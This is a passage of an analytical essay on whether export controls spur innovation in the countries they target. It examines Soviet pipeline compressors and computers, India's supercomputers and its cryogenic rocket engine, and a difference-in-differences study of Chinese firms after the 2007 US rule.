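Gas loses pressure to friction as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressor stations to keep it moving. Soviet factories built their first compressor driven by a gas turbine, a 4-megawatt machine, in 1958. The network relied mainly on machines of 4 to 6 megawatts until the mid-1970s, although the wide new pipelines needed much larger ones. Development of 10-, 16- and 25-megawatt models had started in the 1960s. The 10-megawatt model went into wide use, but only three of the 16-megawatt machines were operating on the West Siberian lines by the end of 1976.

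In 1974 the planners tried a short cut and adapted the engine of the Tu-95 bomber to drive compressors. It delivered only 6.3 megawatts, and the complete machine weighed 45 tons, while an American model with nearly four times the power weighed 35. In 1978 the Soviet trade press praised the adapted units for running an average of 1,970 hours between breakdowns, although they were guaranteed for 8,000. American manufacturers were advertising machines that had run continuously for 25,000 to 40,000 hours.

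The Soviet Union began ordering foreign compressors in 1973. By the end of 1976 it had ordered about 3,000 megawatts of them for roughly $1.2 billion. Converted in the same way as the pipe prices, that was 1.5 to 2 times the nominal cost of domestic equipment, although the foreign machines needed less construction work on site. The planners paid the premium because domestic machines came late and kept failing. Between 1971 and 1975 the country never met more than 58% of its annual target for new compressor stations. Low pressures, leaks, dirty gas and idle compressors reduced what the network could carry. In 1975 the average Soviet gas line had 2.35 times the cross-section of the average American one, but the Soviet system moved only 62% as much gas.

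On 29 December 1981, after Poland's government had imposed martial law, President Reagan banned US sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. His main target was a pipeline of about 4,450 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in West Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border. Hardt and Gold (1982), in a briefing for Congress, wrote that the Soviets planned to triple their gas exports to Western Europe by sending another 40 billion cubic metres a year through it. West European firms were building turbines for the pipeline's compressors around rotors designed by the US company General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American licences.

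America's allies refused to follow the sanctions. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and Italy and West Germany supported their companies in doing so. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Soviet crews finished the line in December 1983, after 18 months of work instead of the standard 36, although not all the compressor stations were ready.

The sanctions may have damaged other parts of the pipeline network. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counted the export line as one of six major gas pipelines in the Soviet plan for 1981–1985; the other five were domestic. Moscow could prioritize the export line and make Soviet consumers wait for the domestic ones.

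Soviet officials responded to the ban by promising to equip the pipeline with a domestic 25-megawatt turbine. That project was already well over a decade old, and planners had once hoped to have a prototype ready for production by 1976. The sanctions gave them a reason to push it harder. But the ban lasted less than eleven months and four major suppliers defied it, so it cannot show what a lasting ban would have induced.

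### Copying IBM and Intel

The Soviet Union designed capable computers of its own in the 1960s. The BESM-6, designed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, could perform about a million operations a second when it entered production near the end of the decade. But rival institutes built machines that could not run one another's programs, and users had little software for any of them. In December 1967 the leadership called for a single family of compatible computers. Over the next two years officials decided to base it on the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. The East European allies joined the project. The first ES computers (the initials stand for "Unified System" in Russian) appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360.

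Soviet and East European engineers copied the instruction set of IBM's System/360 and the way its units connected, but they had to use their own components. They wanted the new computers to run IBM's programs, which would spare them years of writing software. CoCom had made it impossible to buy such computers in large numbers, which helped create the need for domestic machines but did not force the engineers to copy IBM's design. RCA in the United States and English Electric in Britain, which faced no embargo, also built computers that followed much of the System/360's instruction set, because customers wanted compatibility with IBM. Lebedev opposed copying IBM, and some of his colleagues preferred a partnership with the British manufacturer ICL, whose engineers could have helped them.

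The ES programme drew people and factories away from the Minsk and Ural computers, two Soviet families of general-purpose machines that ended in the 1970s. Some independent design continued. Factories kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus computers, which were used in missile defence. But most civilian users now depended on designs that IBM had finished years earlier, and work on the next generation could start only after IBM had released its own. If the embargo induced anything here, it was imitation, which displaced some original work.

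Soviet chipmakers also copied Western designs. Intel introduced its 8080 microprocessor in 1974, and a Soviet copy was in use by 1979. Intel's 8086 followed in 1978, and a Soviet copy was ready by about 1985.

Soviet intelligence supplied many of the originals. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and improve the country's ability to make integrated circuits. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers worldwide were working on technology, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that the intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology, openly or secretly. A colleague said that illegal purchases of machinery for designing and making chips totaled hundreds of millions of dollars. Firms based in the United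 States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

### How far behind the Soviets were

*Hard Then, Harder Now* collects several official American estimates of the gap. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate how far the KGB's acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics. The table lists these estimates alongside the dates of the Soviet copies.

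| Date | Comparison | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | First ES computers and IBM's System/360 | About 7 years |
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics (US Defense Department) | 10–12 years |
| 1978 | Electronics (Mountain) | 2–5 years |
| 1979 | Copy of Intel's 8080 | Up to 5 years |
| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics (US Defense Department) | 4–6 years |
| About 1985 | Copy of Intel's 8086 | About 7 years |

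Taken literally, the Defense Department's two figures mean that Soviet microelectronics made about 16 years' worth of Western progress in ten years, but the two Soviet copies of Intel chips suggest that the gap was, if anything, widening. Two chips are a small sample, and the Soviet military may have received better ones sooner. The CIA did conclude that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. But the Defense Department wanted stricter controls, so it had an interest in showing how much the Soviets had gained from theft.

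Such dates also leave out domestic cost. Engineers can reproduce a chip within five years while the factory's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is still low, which makes each working chip expensive. The date of the first working copy also doesn't show how many more will follow or how long they will last. In the compressor programme, Soviet industry had prototypes of modern machines for years before it could supply reliable ones in the numbers that pipelines needed.

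### How much CoCom explains

Many historians think that the Soviet Union would have lagged even without the embargo. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, blames the Soviet strategy of copying, because the technology had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained. In the West, mass consumer sales of computers and electronics paid for better factories. Soviet chipmakers worked mainly for the military, and little of what they learned reached civilian industry. Factories also had few direct links with enterprises that might supply unusual parts or materials.

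Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet technology imports, attributed the problem to managers' incentives. He wrote in 1982 that Soviet enterprises had no counterpart to the large profits a Western firm may make by taking a risk on a new process. In the chemical industry, which bought Western plants legally, he found that imports led to more imports rather than self-sufficiency. Soviet managers made one group of British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands, which direction to turn the valve and how many times.

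Other energy equipment gives some support to this view. Until the 1970s Soviet oilfields relied on domestic electric pumps to lift oil from ageing wells. The industry had long known that it needed pumps able to lift 1,000 cubic metres a day, but had none ready to test until 1975. It bought about 1,020 American pumps between 1972 and 1977 instead. Doing without imports evidently did not determine how well an industry did. Two other industries imported very little, mostly by choice. Soviet manufacturers of power-station equipment did well enough to export turbines, while coal-mining technology fell far behind that of other countries.

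Yet Hanson also concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, which it helped to delay. Stolen machines are less useful than bought ones because they come without training, spare parts or visits from the maker's engineers, and French cotton spinners had needed that kind of help from foreigners. The scale of the KGB's effort also suggests that the controls hurt, since the Soviets would hardly have assigned a thousand officers to collect things they could easily buy or make.

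Mountain's estimate gives a rough idea of the controls' effect. Later Defense Department figures put the Soviets 10 to 12 years behind at about the same time. Even if the controls had produced all of the two-to-five-year lead he estimated, they would account for at most half of that gap. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, and both came from the department that most favoured controls. On this evidence, CoCom probably added a few years to the Soviet lag in military electronics, and central planning accounts for most of the rest.

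The claim that Western embargoes built Soviet capability is better supported for pipe than for computers. The 1962 embargo may have brought forward the first domestic 1,020 mm pipe, but the Soviets had already decided to make that size and had intended to use better machinery. In computing, they gave up some of their own designs to follow IBM's. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats poor absorption of technology as a Soviet weakness that Chinese firms do not share, so the Soviet record is better evidence about the effects of scarcity in a planned economy than about its effects in general.

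## India: supercomputers and a cryogenic rocket engine

Unlike the Soviet Union, India in the 1980s could buy most Western goods openly, but the United States restricted those that might help it build nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. Two of the resulting disputes have become national success stories. When the United States refused India the supercomputer it wanted, Indian engineers built their own in three years. They took about 20 years to make a cryogenic rocket engine after the United States persuaded Russia not to share the know-how.

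### The Cray that India got

In the mid-1980s the Indian government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It asked for the X-MP/24, a two-processor machine made by the American company Cray Research. American officials hesitated because such computers can also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had close ties with Moscow. In December 1986, with the talks stalled, India was showing interest in a Japanese machine. The Christian Science Monitor reported that some Indians doubted the country needed a supercomputer.

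In a March 1987 letter, President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the two sides had agreed on adequate safeguards for a supercomputer sale (National Security Archive, 1987). In October India settled for the Cray X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two. The sale was worth $20 million, and the United States had never before cleared this model for a developing country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the United States did not consider the larger model "releasable", but that the smaller one met India's needs and used the same type of processor (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

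The famous refusal meant that India got one fewer processor, waited some months longer and lost control over how it used the machine. The Cray went to the national weather centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security there until 1994. In 1992 Indian newspapers complained that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

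A second sale did collapse, in December 1992. Cray had built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990, but India gave up after US officials argued for two years over how to keep it out of weapons work. By March 1993 the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used its components to test spare parts, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). Its technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted it. India had been selling its own machines for more than a year by that time.

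### Many ordinary processors

A Cray X-MP got its speed from a few very fast processors of Cray's own design, whereas a parallel computer divides the work among many slower ones. To forecast the weather, for example, a programmer can split the map into squares and give each square to a different processor, which calculates how the air moves there and exchanges results with the processors handling the neighbouring squares.

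The difficulty is that some steps of a program have to run one after another. If a share p of the work can be divided among n processors, the program runs at most S times as fast as on one processor:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 99% of the work is divided among 256 processors, the speedup S is about 72. The remaining 1% eliminates nearly three quarters of the potential speedup, even before counting the time that processors spend exchanging data.

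The government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 and gave it three years and 375 million rupees to build a parallel computer with a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the project mainly to the delays in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the job. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype within about two years and delivered the full machine, the PARAM 8000, in the summer of 1991.

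Its 256 processors were transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to be linked together. C-DAC developed the rest of the system itself, including more than a million lines of software for the PARAM machines. "Only the chips were imported," Patnaik writes, but the chips were surely the part India would have found hardest to make. When the transputers proved too weak, C-DAC switched in 1992 to the i860, a processor from the American company Intel. The United States restricted exports of finished supercomputers, while American and European firms kept selling the parts for a slower kind.

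Other Indian laboratories built parallel machines in the same way. Patnaik gives speeds for several of them on real programs, in megaflops (millions of operations a second):

| Machine | Builder | Processors | Speed on real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 | C-DAC | 256 Inmos transputers | 100–200 |
| PARAM 8600 | C-DAC | 16 Intel i860s | 100–200 |
| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | 24 Intel i860s | Over 160 |
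| PACE | ANURAG, a defence laboratory | 128 Motorola 68030s | Over 30 |

The PARAM 8000 met its target of one gigaflops only as a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the speed of one processor by 256. On real programs it reached 10 to 20% of that peak. A single Cray X-MP processor had a peak of a little over 200 megaflops, so the first PARAM was probably in the same class as the Cray that India already had. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM, a later model than the 8000, was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, but this figure probably compares theoretical peaks.

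### What PARAM cost and what it could do

C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, promised the prime minister that the project would cost less than a Cray, according to The Better India. It seems to have cost somewhat more. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the investment at 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, at a time when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. Patnaik converts C-DAC's budget to about $12 million, which fits the mid-1990s exchange rate. At the 1988 rate, the budget was closer to $27 million, more than the X-MP/14's price.

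In 1993 a PARAM sold for $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, including four abroad. The foreign buyers included universities in Canada and Germany and a computer-aided design institute in Russia.

The Indian machines saved money partly by leaving users to rewrite their programs for many processors. The weather centre tried to move a forecasting program from its Cray to three Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. By then he worked for Cray's owner, Silicon Graphics. Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, had more success with its own machine, ANUPAM. Dhekne reports that it supplied the weather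 centre with forecasts for five years. But in 1996 the laboratory was planning to buy a Cray for its fastest work, because its own machines would have needed modification.

### What the refusal changed

India would probably have built parallel computers without the dispute. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had one, the Flosolver, working in 1986, before C-DAC existed. According to Patnaik, the laboratory needed more computing power and was following similar work abroad. A government telecommunications centre signed a contract for another parallel machine in February 1988, six months before C-DAC opened. The refusal seems mainly to have made more funding available. Roddam Narasimha, who had led the aerospace laboratory, said a later Flosolver should have been India's first parallel supercomputer, but he couldn't get funds for it in time. Some of the new money went to duplicated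 work, as five public institutions each developed their own design for a small market.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said that India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". In his view, a weaker home-made computer was still a gain for the United States. But while the Cray in New Delhi came with enforceable conditions, no American guarded the PARAM machines, and India could use them for nuclear work and sell them to Iran or Libya. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for her company.

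American licensing became easier. By 1996 Cray was selling in India again. The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reports that Digital Equipment, another American company, shipped a supercomputer that year to the Bangalore institute that had never received its Cray. PARAM may have helped, since a ban is hard to defend when the buyer can make the product itself. But the Clinton administration was also relaxing computer controls for many countries at the time, because cheap mass-produced processors were exceeding the old limits.

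Some Indian engineers distrusted the change. C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, feared that laboratories with new Crays would neglect their own designs and that Washington would then refuse them the next model. The strategy he feared resembles the policy in Bai and colleagues' model, where a leading country later makes its goods cheaper to discourage a rival's research. India's weather centre, NCMRWF, went back to Cray, buying machines in 2001 and 2006, by its own account.

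### Why hydrogen engines are hard

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Both are gases at room temperature. Oxygen becomes liquid at −183 °C and hydrogen at −253 °C. Engineers accept the trouble because the exhaust leaves the engine so fast. The share of a rocket's starting mass that remains after it has gained a speed Δv, with exhaust leaving at speed v, is:

remaining share = e^(−Δv/v)

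Suppose an upper stage has to add 4.5 kilometres a second. If it burns hydrogen, the exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second, and 37% of the starting mass remains after the burn. With propellants that stay liquid at room temperature, the exhaust leaves at about 3 kilometres a second, and only 22% remains. The remaining mass includes the engine and the empty tanks as well as the satellite.

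The cold makes many metals and seals brittle, and the burning gas a few centimetres away is at around 3,000 °C. Hydrogen is so light that the pumps must spin tens of thousands of times a minute to deliver enough of it, and it leaks through gaps too small for other liquids. The engine also has to start in a near vacuum, after the lower stages have shaken it. Even testing one requires special stands and a supply of liquid hydrogen, which India's test site at Mahendragiri could not produce until 1992, according to FlightGlobal.

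### The Glavkosmos contract

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had neglected this technology for years, according to a history of the engine in the Indian magazine Frontline. A team of seven began work in 1971, but ISRO closed the project after 1974. In the mid-1970s a French company offered the know-how for its hydrogen engine for just 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another French engine, the Viking, which burns propellants that need no refrigeration.

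By the early 1980s ISRO wanted to put two-tonne communications satellites into geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, and a cryogenic upper stage was the simplest and cheapest way to do it. ISRO tested a small engine of its own around 1987–88. It estimated that developing a full-sized engine on its own would take about 15 years, or six with imported technology. Japan refused to share its engine, and talks with the United States failed. France asked for 10 billion rupees, a thousand times its earlier price, and India's finance ministry refused.

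In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, agreed to supply two cryogenic stages and the technology to make more, at a price of 2.35 billion rupees. Two months earlier the Indian government had approved ISRO's own, larger engine as part of a new rocket, the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which was to fly in 1995–96. After the deal, ISRO planned to start with the Soviet stage and later replace it with an identical one made in India.

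The contract conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement between the United States and its six main allies to restrict exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, along with their stages, engines and know-how. The Soviet engine exceeded the regime's limit on total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) about 50-fold. In November 1990 the United States had changed its law to impose sanctions on organisations that broke these rules. ISRO went ahead with the contract despite warnings from its own staff.

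In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos, banning licensed exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them, according to the announcement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia, which had inherited the contract, held out for another year. Then the United States offered it $400 million for work on the International Space Station and permission to launch Western satellites, and in September 1993 Russia agreed to follow the missile regime. Its space chief, Yuri Koptev, told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. He added that cancellation would also remove a potential competitor, as India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports. Frontline puts the original contract at $128 million, so his figure for India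 may have included later business. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), neither the regime nor the American law could have stopped the deal if the Soviet Union had kept its former strength.

It is still disputed whether the engine threatened anyone. According to a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, the Russian technology could help Indian rockets reach Beijing and make Indian missiles more accurate. Indian critics answer that a missile has to be ready at short notice, while fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days, as The Wire Science points out. American officials worried less about the engines than about the know-how, including how to integrate rocket stages, which also matters for long-range missiles.

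The revised contract followed that distinction. Russia withheld the know-how but, for the original price, supplied four flight-ready stages instead of two and added two mock-ups for ground tests. ISRO bought three more stages at $3 million each. A later switch from rupees to dollars nearly doubled what India paid in its own currency.

### Twenty years to an Indian engine

The GSLV first flew in April 2001, about five years late, and its Russian engine underperformed. By Frontline's count, only two of the six flights with Russian stages succeeded. Two failed because of the Russian stage and two because of Indian booster motors. ISRO first flew its own cryogenic engine in April 2010. The engine ignited, but a pump feeding it liquid hydrogen stopped almost at once, and the rocket fell into the sea. The next attempt, on 5 January 2014, succeeded.

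ISRO's forecasts from the late 1980s allow a rough estimate of the delay. ISRO expected to need six years with the know-how, which would have meant early 1997, and 15 years without it. Working without it, ISRO took 20 years from the end of 1993. If the six-year plan had overrun by the same proportion, India would have had its engine in 1999. On that assumption, the denial delayed an Indian-made engine by about 15 years, or about 17 if the six-year plan had held.

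India might also have finished sooner if it had never sought a foreign deal. A domestic effort starting in 1988 would have ended in 2003 if it took 15 years, or in 2008 if it took 20. Instead, ISRO set aside its larger engine for a Soviet design and then lost the help it expected.

The delay in using cryogenic engines was much shorter, since India had Russian ones. The Russian engines probably also reduced the pressure to finish the Indian one. Seven Russian stages were enough for years of flights, and the extra ones cost only $3 million each. The British ban on spinning machinery likewise put less pressure on French industry as long as British yarn kept arriving.

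The delay hurt India mainly through lost business. India had hoped to enter the satellite launch market by 2000, and India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance* (1993) predicted that the cancellation would set back that plan. Over the next two decades, India had to pay foreign companies to launch most of its larger communications satellites.

Some people think the denial helped India, and they point to what ISRO can do now. In July 2025 a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic engine launched NISAR, a joint satellite of ISRO and NASA, and QOSHE's *Rocket Politics* (2025) treats the flight as poetic justice. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, concedes that restrictions delayed India's space programme and made it more expensive, but argues that they also made India a competitive supplier of cheap launches. Goswami makes a similar argument about nuclear technology,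 where India took decades to build its own industry after suppliers cut it off over its 1974 nuclear test.

The launch business is weak evidence for this. ISRO's main rocket, the smaller Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, has no cryogenic stage. Its second-stage engine descends from the French Viking, which ISRO acquired with the French company's help. About 35 Indian engineers did 100 person-years of work in France to learn how to make it. The rocket therefore depended a good deal on the kind of teaching that the United States later stopped Russia from providing.

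### Designing around a product and reproducing it

C-DAC took three years to achieve results similar to those of the Cray it had been denied, using a different design and parts that were still on sale. ISRO had to reproduce what it had lost because its rocket needed a stage that matched the Russian one, and this took about 20 years.

C-DAC's job was much easier than ISRO's because it could build a fast computer by combining many small processors. A parallel computer that reaches 15% of its theoretical speed is still useful, and its owner can improve the software while using it, whereas an engine with 15% of its intended thrust is useless, and each flight test uses up a rocket. ISRO could have avoided hydrogen by building a much larger rocket with ordinary propellants, but that would have been an expensive project of its own. C-DAC designed around a shortage using parts it could still get,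 as did the Soviet engineers who welded large pipe from two narrow sheets, and as AI developers do when they train models efficiently on weaker chips. This works only while those parts remain available. If export controls had covered Inmos and Intel processors as well as Crays, C-DAC would have faced a problem more like ISRO's.

The agencies' own accounts usually compare India after its success with India at the time of the refusal. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar 2019), a presentation by a senior director of C-DAC, goes straight from the denied sale to the founding of C-DAC and leaves out the smaller Cray that India bought. A fairer comparison is with an India that had received the larger Cray and continued its aerospace laboratory's parallel-computing project. That India would probably have had less money for parallel computing and fewer engineers trained in it, but it is unlikely to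 have missed the technology, because the whole industry was moving toward it. In Kuvelkar's list of India's fastest computers in 2019, the top three were Crays, and the largest was a parallel machine with 3,315 nodes.

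## Chinese manufacturers after the 2007 US rule on military end uses

The Soviet and Indian cases each concern a few large state projects, and we can't know how those projects would have gone without the embargo. In 2007 the United States restricted a list of goods that ordinary Chinese manufacturers were importing, after a late decision to leave some similar goods off the list. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported the similar, unrestricted ones. They find that the first group went on to do more research and file more patents, which is the most direct evidence so far that a technology control prompts innovation in its target. The study is still a working paper, and the version released through CEPR, a European network of economists, has the same headline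 figures. A Harvard Business School article, *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026), has already brought the study into the policy debate and warns that controls may backfire.

### The rule and the goods left off it

In July 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed new limits on sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. American firms had been able to ship these goods to China without a licence. Under the final rule, in force from 19 June 2007, they needed one if they knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would put a listed item to military use. Civilian buyers could still import the same items without a licence.

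The proposal drew 57 comments totaling more than 1,000 pages. Many companies objected that China could already make the goods or buy them elsewhere. The bureau then reviewed each category for its military usefulness, its availability outside the United States and the volume of American sales to China. It gave the most weight to military usefulness, and more weight to production inside China than to supply from America's partners. The bureau dropped a category if it had limited military use, was widely available and accounted for substantial American sales to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), the review cut the list from 47 control categories to 31, some of which cover software and know-how.

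Liu and colleagues convert the physical goods into six-digit customs product codes. By that count, the proposal covered 77 products. The bureau kept 59, including jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers, optical fibre and navigation instruments. It dropped the other 18, including textile machinery, gear-cutting machines, multimeters, diagnostic reagents and optical instruments for inspecting chip wafers.

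Because customs codes are broad, the 59 products also include portable computers, headphones, ball bearings and electric lamps, although the rule covered only specialised items within these categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to require new licences for only about $5 million worth of goods a year. Liu and colleagues argue that the rule affected more trade than this, because American exporters, especially smaller ones, couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties and gave up sales that might bring penalties. This is plausible, but many of the firms that the study counts as affected had probably never imported anything the rule covered.

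### How difference-in-differences works here

The study covers 10,382 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. Affected firms had imported at least one of the 59 restricted products before 2007. Comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59.

If the authors had only compared affected firms before and after the rule, they would have credited it with everything else that changed in China, where patenting was growing fast. If they had only compared the two groups after 2007, they would have credited it with differences that existed already. Difference-in-differences removes both:

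effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

To take invented numbers, suppose the share of affected firms that apply for a patent in a given year rises from 12% to 20%, while the share of comparison firms rises from 10% to 15.2%. The first group gained 8 percentage points and the second 5.2, so the method attributes the remaining 2.8 points to the rule. The actual estimate comes from a regression:

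y_fct = β·(Treat_f × Post_t) + θ_f + θ_ct + X_f·δ_t + ε_fct

Here y is an outcome, such as research spending, for firm f in county c and year t. Treat equals one for affected firms, Post equals one from 2007 onwards, and β is the effect. θ_f captures lasting differences between firms, and θ_ct captures whatever affected all firms in a county in a given year. X_f holds each firm's earlier sales growth, research spending, patents and inventors, and δ_t lets firms that differed on these measures follow different paths later. The last term is whatever remains unexplained.

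The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't check this directly, but in this study the groups moved together before the rule in both research and patents, which is consistent with the assumption.

The way the bureau chose products is still a reason for doubt. It tended to drop goods that China could get elsewhere and that mattered little to its military, so affected firms relied on inputs that were harder to replace and of more strategic interest. In 2006 the Chinese government also launched a 15-year science plan with large projects in advanced machine tools, large aircraft and mobile communications, all close to products on the final list. The county terms in the regression remove the effects of local policies, but not those of a national programme that favours some industries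 over others. If that programme mainly took effect after 2007, trends before then would not reveal it.

### Imports, research and patents

The table shows the main results. The middle columns show how many firms did an activity at all in a given year, and the last column shows the estimated change in how much of it they did.

| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
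|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Other applications | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

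The import figures probably overstate the rule's effect. Comparison firms had by definition imported none of the 59 products before 2007, so their imports of those products could only rise. An affected firm might have bought one of them only once, and some such firms would have stopped buying even without the rule. Affected firms also became 3.8 percentage points less likely to import controlled goods from countries other than the United States, although a firm that loses its American supplier would normally look for one elsewhere. The rule also covered American goods resold through third countries, which may explain part of that fall.

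In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare restricted products with dropped ones instead of comparing two groups of firms. The estimated fall in US imports is then about 42%, converted in the same way as the headline figure, and is significant only at the 10% level. Affected firms probably lost access to some American goods, but the loss may have been much smaller than 89.5%.

The rise in research and patenting began soon after the rule and lasted to the end of the data. Most of the extra patent applications were unrelated to the controlled goods. Related applications grew by a larger percentage, but from a base of about 0.04 per firm a year, so the increase was under 0.03. Other applications rose by about 0.09 from a base of 0.23. Liu and colleagues conclude that firms adapted in many ways besides replacing what they could no longer import. However, one would also expect a general rise in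 patenting if the affected firms simply worked in faster-moving industries.

Experience with patents seems to have helped. Among firms that had applied for patents before 2007, the share applying in a given year rose by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points among other firms. This fits the idea that a target country needs absorptive capacity to respond, although firms with no earlier research spending also responded. Firms that had never exported spent more on research but filed no more patents. Private firms account for nearly all of the measured response, but the sample has too few state-owned firms to determine how they reacted.

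The percentages for research and patents need more caution than the shares of firms. Many firms reported no research or patents at all, and the logarithm of zero does not exist, so the authors use a similar function that does have a value at zero:

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that percentage effects from this function depend on the units of measurement whenever a policy moves some firms from zero to a positive amount. By their approximation, measuring the same research spending in units a thousand times smaller would raise the 49.1% to about 90%. The choice of scale also affects whether the parallel-trends assumption holds. If patents rise from one to two in one group and from two to four in the other, the trends are parallel in percentages but not in numbers. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) warns that most applications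 of the method will give different answers on different scales. Liu and colleagues do find positive effects on both of the scales they use.

Although affected firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to comparison firms. The fall in sales is significant only at the 10% level, and profits and employment show no clear change. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) also find in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* that Chinese firms patent more but earn less as the two countries' technologies separate, which they describe as costly reinvention. Affected firms may have had less to spend on growth because they spent money replacing or working around inputs they used to buy.

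### Two stricter comparisons

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after pairing each affected firm with another of nearly the same size, productivity, growth, research spending and patent record, and dropping firms without a close match. All the patent results hold, and most are larger than before. The estimated effect on research spending, however, falls by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant. In a typical year before the rule, 83% of the matched firms reported research spending, compared with 32% in the main sample, so few were left that could start spending. The weaker result therefore doesn't refute the original one, but the evidence that controls raised research spending now comes mostly from less research-intensive firms.

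They also used the method from *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018), which gives more weight to comparison firms whose earlier trends ran parallel to those of the affected firms, and to the earlier years that best predict later ones. This weighting can change the estimate considerably. When Arkhangelsky and colleagues studied a Californian tobacco tax, ordinary difference in differences gave a fall of 27 packs of cigarettes per person a year, and their method gave a fall of 13.

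Under this method, the estimated effect on Chinese firms' total patents falls by half and is no longer statistically significant. The effects on related patents and inventors are close to the original estimates but significant only at the 10% level, while the effect on the amount of research spending is somewhat more robust. The drop in the value of controlled imports from all countries nearly disappears, although fewer firms import any. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to sample size, because the method requires data for every year, which leaves only about a third of the observations. They report that the ordinary method is about as imprecise on the same firms. The smaller sample therefore explains the wider margins of error, but not the smaller estimate for total patents.

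The two checks also give conflicting results. The rise in total patents remains with matching but disappears with weighting, and the reverse is true for research spending. Only the increase in patents related to controlled goods is at least marginally significant in every version.

### Domestic suppliers

The claim that controls build up domestic industry depends mostly on how Chinese makers of the controlled products respond. Liu and colleagues identified 1,321 suppliers that sold to affected firms and worked in an industry that makes controlled products. They compared these with 677 suppliers that sold to comparison firms and worked in an industry that makes the dropped products.

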